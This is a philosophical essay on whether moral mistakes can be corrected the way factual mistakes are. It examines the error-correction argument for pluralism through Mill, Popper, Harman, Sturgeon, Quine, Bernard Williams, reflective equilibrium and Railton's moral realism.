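# Whether moral mistakes can be corrected in the way empirical mistakes can

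## The argument that pluralism corrects moral mistakes

The error-correction argument defends pluralism, which here means an arrangement in which power and influence are spread among people with different values who are free to dissent. (Philosophers also use "pluralism" for the theory that there are many basic values.) The argument's defenders think that societies get moral questions wrong much as they get factual questions wrong, and that people who can object, live differently from their neighbours and undo past decisions will notice the mistakes in time and correct them. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement in Victorian England. Around the Second World War, the philosopher of science Karl Popper tied the idea to his account of how science works. More recent writers have used it to argue against lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that govern the future.

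In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. We probably hold some values that are seriously wrong.
2. Where people disagree openly and can reverse their decisions, they find such mistakes and repair them.
3. Concentrated or irreversible control ends that process.
4. So we should keep power spread among people with different values.

A critic could grant the three premises and still resist the conclusion, because dividing power causes problems of its own, such as deadlock, and a defender would have to show that the mistakes are bad enough to justify accepting those problems. But most of the difficulty is in premise 2, because repairing a value takes more than changing it. A value error is a mistake about what is good or right, rather than about the facts or the means to an end. Correcting such an error means removing it because it is an error. Change that doesn't respond to an error is drift,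 and a society could drift for centuries towards views its members like more and more without correcting anything.

Whether moral mistakes exist at all depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. On their view, slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone approved of it. Moral anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist. Some think all moral claims are false. Others think moral truth depends on the attitudes of a person or a society, or on what people would accept under suitable conditions. Still others think moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts.

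### Why expect serious moral mistakes

Mill (1859) pointed out in *On Liberty* that ages are no more infallible than individuals. Every age has held opinions that later ages found false or even absurd, and he thought it certain that the future would reject many opinions then general. Williams (2015) gives the fullest modern version of this argument in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. By a moral catastrophe he means serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of the society share responsibility. He gives two arguments that present-day Western societies are probably in the middle of one without knowing it.

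One of Williams's arguments is inductive. Nearly every other society has oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars, or routinely tortured people, and many of those responsible seem to have believed they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified and enslaved people. Like them, we can see how much our values have improved but not how much improvement is left to make. Williams says he is not a historian and that his claim that these people were sincere is largely his own impression.

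A deeper difficulty than the history is that the induction counts past mistakes by present values. If values only ever drifted, each generation would still judge its ancestors wrong, simply because their values differed from its own, and the record would look just as it does now. So the record supports premise 1 only for someone who already thinks that there is something for values to be wrong about. Williams acknowledges that he is writing for fellow moral realists, and that a relativist or non-realist would deny that there is any objective morality to transgress against. This is a little quick, since some anti-realists have their own accounts of moral error. But because his paper assumes realism, it cannot settle the question between realists and anti-realists.

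His other argument is disjunctive, meaning that it adds up many separate ways of being wrong. Imagine fifteen independent propositions, each denying that something is a catastrophe, such as legal abortion, the American incarceration rate, or rich countries' neglect of world poverty. If we are 95% sure of each, we should be only about 46% sure that all fifteen are true (0.95 to the power of 15), which leaves a 54% chance that at least one is false. Small chances matter because the stakes are so large. If a pig has a hundredth of a person's consciousness, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing the hundred million pigs that Americans slaughter each year is as wrong as killing a million people.

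Williams calls the figure conservative. A full list would have more than fifteen items, and some of the possible mistakes exclude each other (we may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both), which raises the chance of making at least one. If all fifteen excluded each other, that chance would be fifteen times 5%, or 75%. Dependence between mistakes can also lower the chance. If a person's moral outlook tends to be sound or unsound as a whole, the mistakes cluster, and in the extreme case where all fifteen always occur together, the chance is only 5%.

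A second reservation matters more for premise 1. Only some of the possible mistakes on Williams's list are mistakes in values. Whether a fetus or a pig has moral standing is a question of value, but whether a religious upbringing damages children's minds is partly a question of fact, and whether long prison terms prevent crime is a question about means. If ten of the fifteen propositions concerned values, the same calculation would give a 40% chance of at least one catastrophic value error, which is still alarming but too low to justify "probably".

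### Why expect disagreement to find them

Mill began his case for premise 2 by arguing that whoever silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility, because he decides the question for other people without letting them hear the other side. The silenced opinion may be true, or it may be partly true and supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if the opinion is false, people who never have to defend the truth come to hold it as a prejudice and forget what it means. An obvious objection is that governments must act on fallible judgement all the time, and we accept this when they collect taxes. Mill answered that relying on an opinion because it has survived every chance to refute it is very different from protecting it from refutation.

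Mill thought people need both discussion and experience to correct their mistakes, since someone has to argue about what an experience shows. He therefore called for "experiments of living", in which people are free to try different ways of life, short of injury to others, just as they should be free to hold different opinions. Practice can then show what each way of life is worth. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has since built an account of moral learning on this idea. Mill could judge these experiments by utility, in a broad sense, which he took to be the ultimate standard in ethics. Someone who does not share that view can watch the same experiment and disagree about how it came out.

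Mill thought that correcting a mistake could take a long time. He called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution, since persecutors have often suppressed true opinions. A true opinion's only advantage, in his view, is that people will keep rediscovering it over the ages until it appears at a time when it can survive.

In his political writings, Popper placed the same hope in institutions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper: Political Philosophy*, he credited the Athenians of the fifth century BCE with the first open society because he thought they were the first to examine their own values and traditions critically. For him, the political question was how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, and he valued democracy mainly as a way of changing governments without violence. *Popper's Open Society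 and Its Problems* (Shearmur 2023) explains why people with different values matter to this. Popper thought that everyone sees the world through preconceptions that nobody can shed alone, and that what objectivity we have comes from contact with people whose preconceptions differ from ours, provided we think we might learn from them.

That proviso is demanding, and Shearmur, who admires Popper, doubts that present institutions meet it. He is unsure how citizens' criticism, as opposed to mere expressions of feeling, reaches those who decide, and he thinks social media have made it harder to learn across differences. Premise 2 therefore requires more than the presence of people who disagree.

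The clearest illustrations of premise 3 are legal. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred later amendments on the matter. The states never ratified it. Williams argues that even the supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong and should have refused to make the policy irrevocable. He recommends sunset clauses instead, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it. He also sees a despotic government whose only aim is to stay in power as an obstacle to reform.

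Yet he does not reach the conclusion in step 4. He wants fast intellectual progress and a society flexible enough to act on it, and he is willing to consider large sacrifices for them, including less privacy and an education system that concentrates on the most talented children. He concedes that such measures might themselves need to be reversed. A reader who shared his aims could in principle favour a strong central authority devoted to moral research. The argument for pluralism therefore also needs the empirical claim that such an authority would be worse at finding its own mistakes than a divided society would.

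### How physicists corrected a mistake about light

The argument relies on a comparison with factual inquiry, in which the 1919 test of general relativity is an example of correction. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc. A Newtonian calculation gave half that. During the solar eclipse of May 1919, British astronomers photographed the stars around the darkened Sun from Príncipe, off the coast of West Africa, and from Sobral in Brazil, then compared the plates with photographs of the same stars taken when the Sun was elsewhere. The stars appeared displaced by roughly the amount Einstein had predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how strongly this kind of case impressed Popper. Einstein had made a prediction that could have refuted his theory, whereas Popper could imagine no human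 behaviour that would have contradicted the theories of the psychoanalysts Freud and Adler.

But one of the telescopes at Sobral gave a figure close to the Newtonian one, and the astronomers discounted it because they thought the instrument had lost its focus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper: Philosophy of Science*, scientists whose prediction fails can revise the theory, drop it for a rival, or keep it and change an auxiliary hypothesis (a background assumption, such as that the telescope was in focus). Popper acknowledged that every test ends with an observation report that researchers agree to accept. He compared the researchers to a jury, which decides by agreement what happened but can be wrong, so a court may later overturn its verdict. Much more precise measurements of the bending of light later agreed with Einstein's prediction.

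Four things made this a correction and not a change of fashion:

- **Standard:** something the belief can fail to match. Here it was the path that light in fact takes near the Sun.
- **Signal:** something that shows the failure, in this case the displaced images on the plates.
- **Response:** a process that reacts to the signal. Physicists argued over the plates, repeated the measurement and gave up Newton's theory as the exact account of gravity.
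- **Retention:** a way of keeping the result, through publication, teaching and instruments that let anyone check it again.

This four-part test is this reference's own and does not come from Popper or his critics. Its parts can fail separately. Mill's persecuted truths lacked retention, because someone discovered them but others suppressed them. A censor who stops complaints blocks the signal. If there is no standard, an apparent signal only moves people, and their response is drift rather than correction.

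### Popper's parallel between facts and standards

Popper came closest to a general defence of moral correction in "Facts, Standards, and Truth", an addendum to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* written in the early 1960s. In it he called relativism the main philosophical malady of the time. He defined it as the theory that the choice between competing theories is arbitrary, because there is no objective truth, or no theory comes nearer to it than another, or there is no way to tell which theory is better. He thought moral relativism rested at least partly on intellectual relativism, and he answered both together.

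In the addendum, a "standard" is a norm or policy that people may adopt, such as a set of traffic rules. In the four-part test, the standard is whatever the norm would have to match. *Facts, Standards and Truth*, a chapter of an online guide to the book, sets out Popper's parallel between facts and standards. People can look for true theories without a criterion that certifies truth, because truth is the aim of inquiry. In the same way, they can argue about norms without a criterion of rightness. Knowledge of facts has many sources, beginning with tradition, and none is an authority. Philosophers have wanted an authority for ethics and have proposed feelings of pleasure and pain, a moral sense, or practical reason, but Popper rejected them all as authorities. He thought we do have something like an intuition of right and wrong, and cannot do without it, but that it often misleads us "in the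 most dangerous manner". We first pick up norms by imitating others, as if the norms were fixed, and later learn by trial and error from what goes wrong in our actions and policies.

He even spoke of discoveries in this field. One of his examples was the golden rule, which he thought people could perhaps improve by treating others, where possible, as those others wish to be treated.

Popper then admitted an asymmetry. When people propose a norm, discuss it and decide to adopt it, their decision may be said to create the norm, but scientists who adopt a hypothesis in this way do not in the same sense create a fact. A second asymmetry follows, in that we can judge facts by norms but cannot judge norms by facts. Popper insisted that asking whether a state of affairs meets a norm is very different from asking whether we like it, because our likes are themselves facts that can be judged by norms.

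The first asymmetry does less damage than it may seem if we separate the question of whether a rule exists from the question of whether it is good. A rule of the road exists because a legislature adopted it, so the legislature can hardly be wrong about its existence, but the vote does not settle whether the rule is good. This distinction does not fully solve the problem, however. A jury's verdict can be false because something happened on a certain night, whatever the jury decides. For a norm to be mistaken in the same way, there has to be something besides adoption that it can fail to match, and the addendum treats rightness as an aim without saying what it consists in.

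Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, raises a related objection to the main text of *The Open Society*. Popper suggested there that we can test a moral decision in something like an experiment, by imagining its concrete consequences and letting our conscience judge them. Cornelissen replies that we would still need a norm for which consequences are acceptable, and Popper says we make such norms ourselves. Popper also compared eliminating suffering to eliminating false theories. This looks more promising, since suffering is hard to ignore and might be a moral counterpart to the displaced stars. Cornelissen grants that severe pain is urgent but denies that what comes first in an emergency must be the highest goal in life as a whole. On the four-part test, he accepts suffering as a signal of sorts but denies that it supplies the standard.

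Some complained that Popper remained a relativist because he had no absolute moral standards. He replied that having one would be of little practical help, because an opponent could refuse to accept it, and nobody can argue a person into taking arguments seriously. This is true, and equally true of physics, but it concerns how people respond to a standard and doesn't settle the question about the standard itself.

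### Three mistakes behind one policy

When a government drops a bad policy, the lesson it has learned is often not the moral one people readily assume. Suppose an official gives the good posts to the well-born, partly because he thinks people of low birth are less capable and partly because he thinks a society with clear ranks is better in itself. He also expects this policy to keep the peace.

His belief about ability is factual. If he lets low-born candidates sit the same examination and they do as well as the others, he has a standard (how capable they are), a signal (the marks) and every reason to respond. His belief about the peace is instrumental, a belief about how to achieve an end, and riots over appointments would count against it in the same way. The third belief is a value, so he can accept the marks, regret the riots and still think a ranked society is better without contradicting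 himself. This follows from Popper's own view, explained in the abstract of *Making Sense of Critical Dualism*, that no belief about how things are logically commits us to a decision about what to do.

Williams compares two men who advocate genocide against Jews. One believes in a Jewish conspiracy against civilisation, and the other believes that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. Williams finds neither much guiltier than the other. That may be right about their guilt, but their mistakes would have to be corrected differently. Proof that there is no conspiracy would remove the first man's reason for advocating genocide and not the second man's.

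Real people's factual beliefs and values are seldom so separate. The official may value rank only because he thought it went with ability, and then the examination results could make him give up both the factual belief and the value. Or he may value rank so much that he explains the results away by saying that someone coached the candidates, much as the astronomers blamed a telescope, but with less justification. An official who opens his posts to everyone after seeing the marks looks the same from outside whether he has given up only the factual belief or the value as well. The history of a reform can therefore show many corrections without showing that anyone corrected a value.

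If people could disagree openly, a man who believes in hereditary rank would hear from the low-born what it is like to be passed over. Someone would ask whether he would accept the rule if he turned out to have been a foundling, and he might see a neighbouring province manage contentedly without ranks. Any of these might change his mind. But the change would be a correction only if they showed him that he was wrong about rank, and he could reply to each that he had simply cared more about rank than about the consideration it raised.

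## Whether moral beliefs are tested by experience

The believer in hereditary rank could answer all his neighbours' objections by saying that he cared more about rank, but an astronomer devoted to Newton could not have answered the photographs of displaced stars that way for long. If people can correct moral beliefs as they correct beliefs about light, something in moral life has to show that a belief has failed, as the photographs did. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman made the best-known argument that nothing does.

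### The proton and the burning cat

Harman (1977), in "Ethics and observation", the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, began by accepting that people make moral observations and can use them to test moral principles. In his example, if you turn a corner and see children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, you don't have to work out that this is wrong, because you can see it. Your upbringing has something to do with that, but all observation depends on what the observer already believes. Nobody could see children burning a cat without knowing what cats, gasoline and fire are.

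Harman found the difference in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a sealed container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." His training partly explains the thought, but the best explanation also includes a proton that caused the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. But to explain your thought that the children are doing wrong, we need the children, the gasoline, the cat and your moral outlook. Harman argued that supposing the act really is wrong adds nothing to the explanation.

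He noticed that "observation" is ambiguous here. It can mean the thing you observe, that the act is wrong, and a principle against causing unnecessary suffering may explain that very well. It can also mean your observing it, which is an event in your mind that the principle doesn't seem to explain. In physics a chain of explanation runs from the theory to the proton, the trail and the physicist's thought, whereas in ethics it stops at the wrongness of the act and doesn't explain the observer's thought.

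On the four-part test, this means that moral judgements give no signal, since a signal has to depend on the standard. Similarly, a fuel gauge stuck at "full" is useless even when the tank is full.

Harman left open whether there are moral facts. Facts about the average American citizen don't explain what anyone observes about a particular American, yet there are such facts, because we can define them exactly in terms of facts about individual citizens. Colours are harder to define in physical terms, but we still mention them in explanations, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Moral facts might similarly consist of facts about people's interests, and then evidence about interests would be moral evidence. But no precise definition was available, and Harman could think of no case in which mentioning the moral facts improved the explanation of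 a moral judgement.

### Sturgeon's even-handed test

In *Moral Explanations*, Nicholas Sturgeon (1985) replied that people often explain things by moral facts. He proposed a test, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009): if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining some fact, the fact would have obtained even if the assumption had been false. One of his examples is that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. Had Hitler not been depraved, he would not have ordered it, so by this test his depravity is relevant to the explanation. The wrongness of what the children did to the cat is also relevant to explaining why you thought it wrong. For their act not to have been wrong, they would have had to be doing something different, such as washing gasoline out of the cat's fur, and then you would not have thought it wrong.

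Harman's defender will object that this is unfair, because if everything about the burning cat stayed the same except that burning cats was morally fine, you would still think it wrong. Sturgeon replied that the same is true of the physicist. If the trail and the physicist's training stayed the same but the theory connecting such trails with protons were false, the physicist would still think, "There goes a proton." According to Pomona College's lecture notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Sturgeon conceded that a false moral theory misleads the people who hold it, but a false scientific theory does the same. A test strict enough to exclude moral facts therefore also excludes protons.

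This defeats Harman's test as he stated it. It does less to show that experience can correct moral mistakes, because a physicist with a false theory tends eventually to meet observations that conflict with it. In 1932 Carl Anderson photographed trails in a cloud chamber that curved as a positively charged particle's would. The proton was the obvious candidate, but the trails were much longer than a proton with that curvature could have left, so Anderson concluded that he had found a new, far lighter particle, the positron. By contrast, crowds in early modern Paris gathered to watch cats burn at midsummer. If they thought that a cat's pain was no reason to stop, nothing the cats did would have surprised them, because they could have been right about every visible detail and still wrong about whether the pain mattered.

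Sturgeon could reply that Anderson also needed mostly sound background beliefs to recognise a trail that did not fit them, and that moral learners start from beliefs that are roughly right. That may be true of some of them, but the error-correction argument is about serious mistakes, and it offers little to people who have made one.

Slides from another MIT OpenCourseWare course give two further defences of moral evidence. The first answers the objection that Hitler's hatreds and ambitions already explain what he did, so his depravity explains nothing. A pigeon trained to peck at red dots pecks at a crimson one. The dot's being crimson was enough to cause the peck, but its being red was still relevant, and depravity may be related to particular hatreds as red is to crimson. (Peter Railton's suggestion that injustice leads to unrest is another explanation of this kind.) The second defence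 is that evidence doesn't have to be explained by what it is evidence for. Staying out too long in today's sun is evidence of a sunburn tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunburn explains nothing about today. This is correct, but we can infer the sunburn only because we have seen both sun and sunburn many times and know how they go together. To infer wrongness from suffering in the same way, we would already need to know that the two go together, which the Parisian crowd would have denied.

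Philosophers have not settled whether experience tests moral beliefs. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, surveyed the limits of Sturgeon's test and still argued that some explanations need moral properties. Sinclair argued that expressivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes, can also accept statements that trace the revolution of 1917 to the unjust treatment of workers. If so, even many good moral explanations would not show that there are moral facts for our beliefs to match.

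### Quine's complaint and Flanagan's reply

The logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1978) argued in *On the Nature of Moral Values* that ethics is "methodologically infirm" compared with science because observation can't test moral standards the way it tests scientific predictions. Astronomers could use Einstein's theory to predict where stars should appear, then check whether they appeared there. We can also observe the acts that a moral code applies to, but we have only our moral standards to judge whether those acts are wrong, so the acts cannot contradict the standards.

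Scientists with rival theories can appeal to reports that all competent witnesses accept on the spot, such as that the needle points to 5. Quine thought ethics had no such reports, and Feleppa (2001), in *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, explains that on this view moral disputes have no empirical checkpoints. A Parisian and a modern visitor would agree that the cat was on fire and screaming, so looking again would not settle their dispute over whether burning it was wrong.

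In *Quinean ethics*, Owen Flanagan (1982) used Quine's holism against him. Quine thought that our beliefs form a web and are tested against experience together, which is why the eclipse astronomers could blame a telescope instead of Einstein's theory. Flanagan saw no reason to exclude moral beliefs from this web. He also thought that acting on a moral conception breaks the circle Quine described, because people have to live with the consequences.

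Suppose some friends start a commune because they think a life without private possessions is the best one, and after three years they are quarrelsome and miserable. Their experience is evidence against something, perhaps their prediction that sharing would make them happy or the way they organised the commune. It counts against their belief that a life without possessions is best only if they accept that the best life should not make people miserable. A member who admires self-denial could regard the misery as necessary for a good life. Holists would not see this as a defect, since scientists also choose which belief to give up when a prediction fails. But scientists who keep protecting the same belief have to explain away more and more failed predictions, whereas the admirer of self-denial never predicted happiness.

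Flanagan's reply therefore works best for values that come with expectations about how people will live and feel, as many do. It also fits his later view. In *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong treat ethics as part of human ecology, the study of how people can live well in their circumstances, and defend a "pluralistic relativism". On such a view, experience can rule out ways of life that suit nobody, but more than one morality will remain. Quine still has defenders, including Alican, whose book *Quine on Ethics* (2021) is devoted to Quine's few pages on the subject and answers Flanagan and other critics in turn.

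### What agreement would show

If observation cannot settle moral disputes, agreement among people who began far apart might still show that they had found a moral truth. Bernard Williams (not the Williams who wrote on moral catastrophes) thought this depends on why they came to agree. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that in science we can coherently hope people will converge on an answer, and that the best explanation will be that the answer represents how things are. In ethics, at least at a general level, we cannot coherently hope for this. Humanity might come to share one ethical outlook, he thought, but the truth of that outlook would not be what had brought people to it.

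This relies on what Bernard Williams called the absolute conception of the world, a description that investigators very different from us could also reach and that would help explain how each of us comes to see the world as we do. Hilary Putnam complained in his Gifford Lectures that all of Williams's arguments rest on this notion. Readers who doubt that even physics gives us such a description will find the contrast between science and ethics less sharp.

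Bernard Williams thought that people can be wrong about some moral matters. He called concepts such as "coward", "lie" and "brutality" thick concepts, which give people reasons for action but whose application also depends on the facts. Suppose that a village calls a boy a coward for running from a fire, and then learns that he ran to fetch help. The villagers withdraw the word, and they are right to, because by their own standard he wasn't a coward. Williams allowed that people who use such concepts carefully can have moral knowledge. But the news about the boy doesn't bear on whether it is good to sort people into the brave and the cowardly at all.

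He compared this with colour. Once we understand how eyes and light work, we can see why colour vision reliably helps us get around the physical world, so the explanation also supports our trust in it. If we understood equally well how a people acquired its moral concepts, we would see that these help its members get around their social world. But other peoples use other concepts to get around other social worlds, and we would still have to ask whose way of living is better.

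Bernard Williams's other demand is for a theory of error. Physicists who gave up Newton's theory could explain why it had looked right for two centuries, since its predictions are almost the same as Einstein's at ordinary speeds and in weak gravity. According to a review of Williams's essays in Standpoint, he pressed this demand against Thomas Nagel, who believed in objective moral truths. If liberalism rests on universal human reason, why did earlier ages not think of it or accept it? The obvious answer, that self-interest blinded the people who benefited from the old arrangements, doesn't tell us who is in error, because self-interest explains why the low-born believe in careers open to talent just as well as it explains why the well-born believe in rank. Williams similarly complained that ethical beliefs in general have too many credible explanations that do not mention truth.

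He did not prove his conclusion. He wrote that he could see no convincing account of how reflection might lead people to moral truth, and somebody may yet supply one. He also allowed that there could be an objective inquiry into which kind of life would be best for human beings, though he doubted that facts about human nature would determine a single answer.

### Room 306

People can discover that two of their moral beliefs conflict without making an observation. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they cohere, which relies on this kind of discovery. Two of Harman's examples show how it works.

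Six accident victims arrive at a hospital. The doctor can save the worst injured by giving him all her attention, or save the other five by letting him die. It seems clear that she should save the five, which suggests the principle that if we must choose between five people living and one dying, or one living and five dying, we should choose the first. But suppose five patients each need a different organ to survive, and a healthy man who is in the hospital for routine tests could supply them all. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up for his organs, yet nearly everyone judges that she must not.

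The conflict between the principle and the judgement shows that at least one of them is mistaken. She could dismiss the judgement as squeamishness, much as the astronomers dismissed a telescope, or she could drop the principle. More likely she will amend the principle so that a doctor may choose whom to save but may not kill one person to save others.

This fits both cases, so she looks for a counterexample. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to another track, where it will kill one. Many people who would protect the man in Room 306 would throw the switch, even though that kills one person to save five. So she amends the principle again: nobody may use a person's death as the means of saving others. The surgeon needs the man's organs, whereas switching the trolley would save the five even if the second track were empty. The principle now fits all three judgements.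 She can then ask whether anything besides this fit supports it, for instance whether it follows from a wider view about what people owe each other, and whether she accepts what else that view implies. When no conflicts remain, she has reached equilibrium, though a new case could disturb it.

At each step she learned that she had to revise one of her beliefs, but not which one. A utilitarian could keep the first principle, accept that the man in Room 306 should die, and reach a different equilibrium. Bernard Williams compared this with the study of language, where linguists can record two dialects if speakers disagree about whether a sentence is correct. Two doctors who disagree about Room 306 can't just record their disagreement, because the man will either live or die. Williams thought the method made good sense for people who are determined to live together on publicly stated principles,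 and who want agreement more than they want to express their own outlooks. That is a good reason to use the method in such a society, but it makes agreement the aim, and people can agree on a mistake.

Moral beliefs can also be coherent and wrong. If an official who prefers the well-born holds that rank is good in itself, judges every appointment accordingly and has a theory of human nature to match, reflective equilibrium gives him no reason to revise his beliefs. A defender of the method may say that no real person is so consistent, and that anyone who cares about pain, fairness and his own children will find a conflict among his beliefs if he thinks for long enough. This is plausible, but he may resolve the conflict by giving up the wrong belief.

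In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing, and his conscience tells him to turn Jim in. He can't bring himself to do it, and he concludes that he is wicked rather than that his principles are wrong. Bennett uses the novel to separate sympathy from moral judgement, and points out that sympathy can conflict with good moralities as well as bad ones. Huck was right to follow his feelings, but a judge who lets off a charming fraudster out of pity may be wrong to do so, even though the conflict feels much the same to both.

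### The comparison with mathematics

Perhaps moral beliefs don't need to be tested by experience to be corrected. Mathematicians don't test theorems by observation, but they do correct mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Eleven years later Percy Heawood, using only pencil and paper, found a map on which one step of the proof failed. Kempe admitted the mistake but could not repair it, and no lasting proof appeared until 1976.

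Harman replied that physicists use mathematics whenever they explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly, and that nothing similar seems to hold for moral principles. But this doesn't explain how Kempe's mistake was exposed, because no physicist's observation played any part in that. Even if Harman is right about where mathematics gets its support, mathematicians still correct particular errors by reasoning alone, so a subject can have a signal of error without observation.

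Heawood could rely on a shared idea of proof. A proof moves from stated assumptions by steps that anyone with the training can check, and nearly all mathematicians agree on whether a step is valid. Once Heawood produced his map, Kempe could not say that he gave it less weight. The utilitarian can say much the same about Room 306, and no agreed procedure would show him wrong.

Bernard Williams gave two more differences between mathematics and morality. First, if people from another culture seemed to deny that 5 + 7 = 12, we would first suspect a mistranslation, but nobody supposes that moral disagreement between cultures is mostly bad translation. Second, every consistent piece of mathematics belongs to mathematics, even if it is dull or useless, so geometers can study both a space with parallel lines and one without them. But two consistent moralities can conflict over what to do with one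 patient, and the doctor can't follow both.

Some disputes in mathematics look more like moral ones. Mathematicians have disagreed about which axioms to accept, and a minority, the intuitionists, reject some forms of proof that most of their colleagues use every day. Proof cannot settle these disputes, because they are about where proofs start or what counts as one. Some moral disputes are about consequences that people have failed to draw, and these can be settled by finding the mistake, as happened with Kempe's proof. But a great many, including the one over Room 306, resemble the disputes about axioms, though mathematicians can mostly carry on with their work without resolving theirs. The comparison with mathematics therefore supports one part of moral correction, finding out that we have contradicted ourselves.

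### What could serve as a moral signal

Consistency is the most dependable candidate for a test of moral beliefs because it doesn't depend on anyone's upbringing. A person who claims that all people are equal but treats some as property has made a mistake by anyone's standards. The test's weakness is that he can become consistent by giving up the claim about equality.

Judgements about cases are richer because they can show that a principle is wrong even when it contains no contradiction, as Room 306 did. But their value depends on whose judgements they are, and people who grew up together are likely to share blind spots. A pluralist therefore has a reason to want judgements from people with other upbringings, since a case that troubles nobody in one community may trouble everyone in another. Sturgeon and Harman would still disagree about what that reaction is evidence of.

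The third signal is complaint from the people affected. Its advantage over the other two is that it reaches the believer from outside, whether or not he has reflected on anything. Part of a complaint is usually factual. The low-born candidate reports that he did well in the examination and has no work, and the official can check both. The rest is a claim that he deserved better. Complaints are also the signal that rulers can most easily stop, which is why the argument for dividing power relies on them so heavily.

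The official will hear complaints from the low-born when he passes them over and from the well-born once he stops. Each complaint is good evidence that someone bears a burden. To tell which complaint is evidence of a mistake, he needs a view about which burdens are fair to impose, and that view is also a moral belief.

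## Correction if moral facts are independent of us

Moral realists think that the official's view about which burdens are fair is true or false whatever he or anyone else believes, so it can be mistaken. That doesn't guarantee that anything will show him the mistake. A moral fact could reveal it only by affecting what people see, feel or conclude, and realists disagree about whether moral facts can have such effects. Naturalist realists think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, such as facts about people's needs, and have effects as other natural facts do. Non-naturalists think that moral facts are of another kind and cause nothing.

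### How an injustice might show itself

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, worked out how a society might learn from natural moral facts. In his view, something independent of us can explain our experience only if it is what it is whatever we think of it and also acts on us, so that our plans succeed or fail in ways we did not expect. He called this action on us feedback, and it corresponds to the signal in the four-part test.

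Railton began with what is good for one person. Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew everything about his body and situation, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, and Railton took this to be roughly what it means for clear fluids to be good for him. Lonnie can learn to want them without understanding why they help. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys some 7-Up because the sign reminds him of home, and the next morning he feels much better. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad. His wants have moved closer to his interests because acting on the mistaken ones made him feel bad.

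For morality, Railton asked what it would be rational to approve of if everyone's interests counted equally and we had full and vivid information about them. He called this criterion social rationality, and he thought an arrangement was morally right to the extent that it met it. A society can learn about social rationality in steps:

1. It neglects the interests of some group, whose members therefore have cause for discontent.
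2. If circumstances allow, their discontent shows, perhaps as low morale, disobedience or revolt.
3. The group and its allies press for fuller recognition of its interests.
4. Social practices, and the norms that people teach their children, come to give those interests more weight.

Everyone in an unjust society, including the neglected group, may think it just while morale sinks and authority weakens, and may come to believe it unjust only later. Railton compared this with a roof that collapses because its rafters ought to have been thicker for that much snow, whatever the builder thought of them.

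Harman could object that the neglect alone is the explanation, and that calling it unjust adds nothing. But if injustice consists in neglecting people's interests, to explain something by the neglect is already to explain it by the injustice. Railton pointed out that chemists could still explain things by valence, an atom's capacity to combine with others, after physicists had explained valence itself.

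Railton's historical examples include rebellions against feudal estates and later movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining. Discontent has also won concessions in very hierarchical societies, so the mechanism doesn't depend on democracy. He expected it to work best where nearly everyone can harm others and has similar interests. That would explain why rules against theft, violence and promise-breaking are so well established, and why slavery, caste and the subordination of women lasted so long. This fits history fairly well, but a cynic would predict the same pattern. If moral rules were only truces between people able to hurt each other, they would also be firmest where power was most equal.

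### People who cannot make trouble

Railton recognised that the mechanism often fails. A neglected group may have learned from childhood to want very little, or may be too scattered or too frightened to organise. Plantation slavery in the Americas, which he thought among the most brutal arrangements ever to exist, appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

Suppose the merchants of a port underpay its dockers and seamstresses by the same amount. The dockers strike, ships wait in the harbour, and within a month the dockers' pay goes up. The seamstresses sew alone at home, hardly know each other, and lose their work if they complain. The merchants will learn that they wronged the dockers. If they then recover the money by paying the seamstresses even less, correcting one mistake will have made another worse. Railton allowed for this too, since he thought the same pressures could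 lead people to take some interests into account and disregard others.

Railton claimed at most an uneven long-run trend towards including groups with some ability to mobilise, which children and future generations lack. Other people sometimes press their case, and Railton explained this by saying that we come to include other people's interests in our own, but he said little about how this happens. The pigs in Williams's argument about moral catastrophes are in an even worse position, because Railton's moral point of view is impartial but human.

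The pressure therefore depends on how much trouble people can cause, whereas the standard counts their interests equally. The official could use the standard to decide which complaints to heed, by asking which arrangement a fully informed person who counted everyone equally would approve. But he doesn't think everyone counts equally, and riots can't show him that they do. Railton conceded that someone can accept that a practice is rational from an impartial point of view and still ask whether it is right, and that nobody can prove a definition. So discontent can correct rulers who think everyone matters but have misjudged what some people need, but it is much less useful for correcting rulers who mistakenly think some people matter less.

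He may also give way without learning anything. If he opens his posts to the low-born only to stop the riots, his values stay the same, but the policy has been corrected, since it changed because it neglected people's interests. His successors, who will grow up working beside low-born colleagues, may not share his values.

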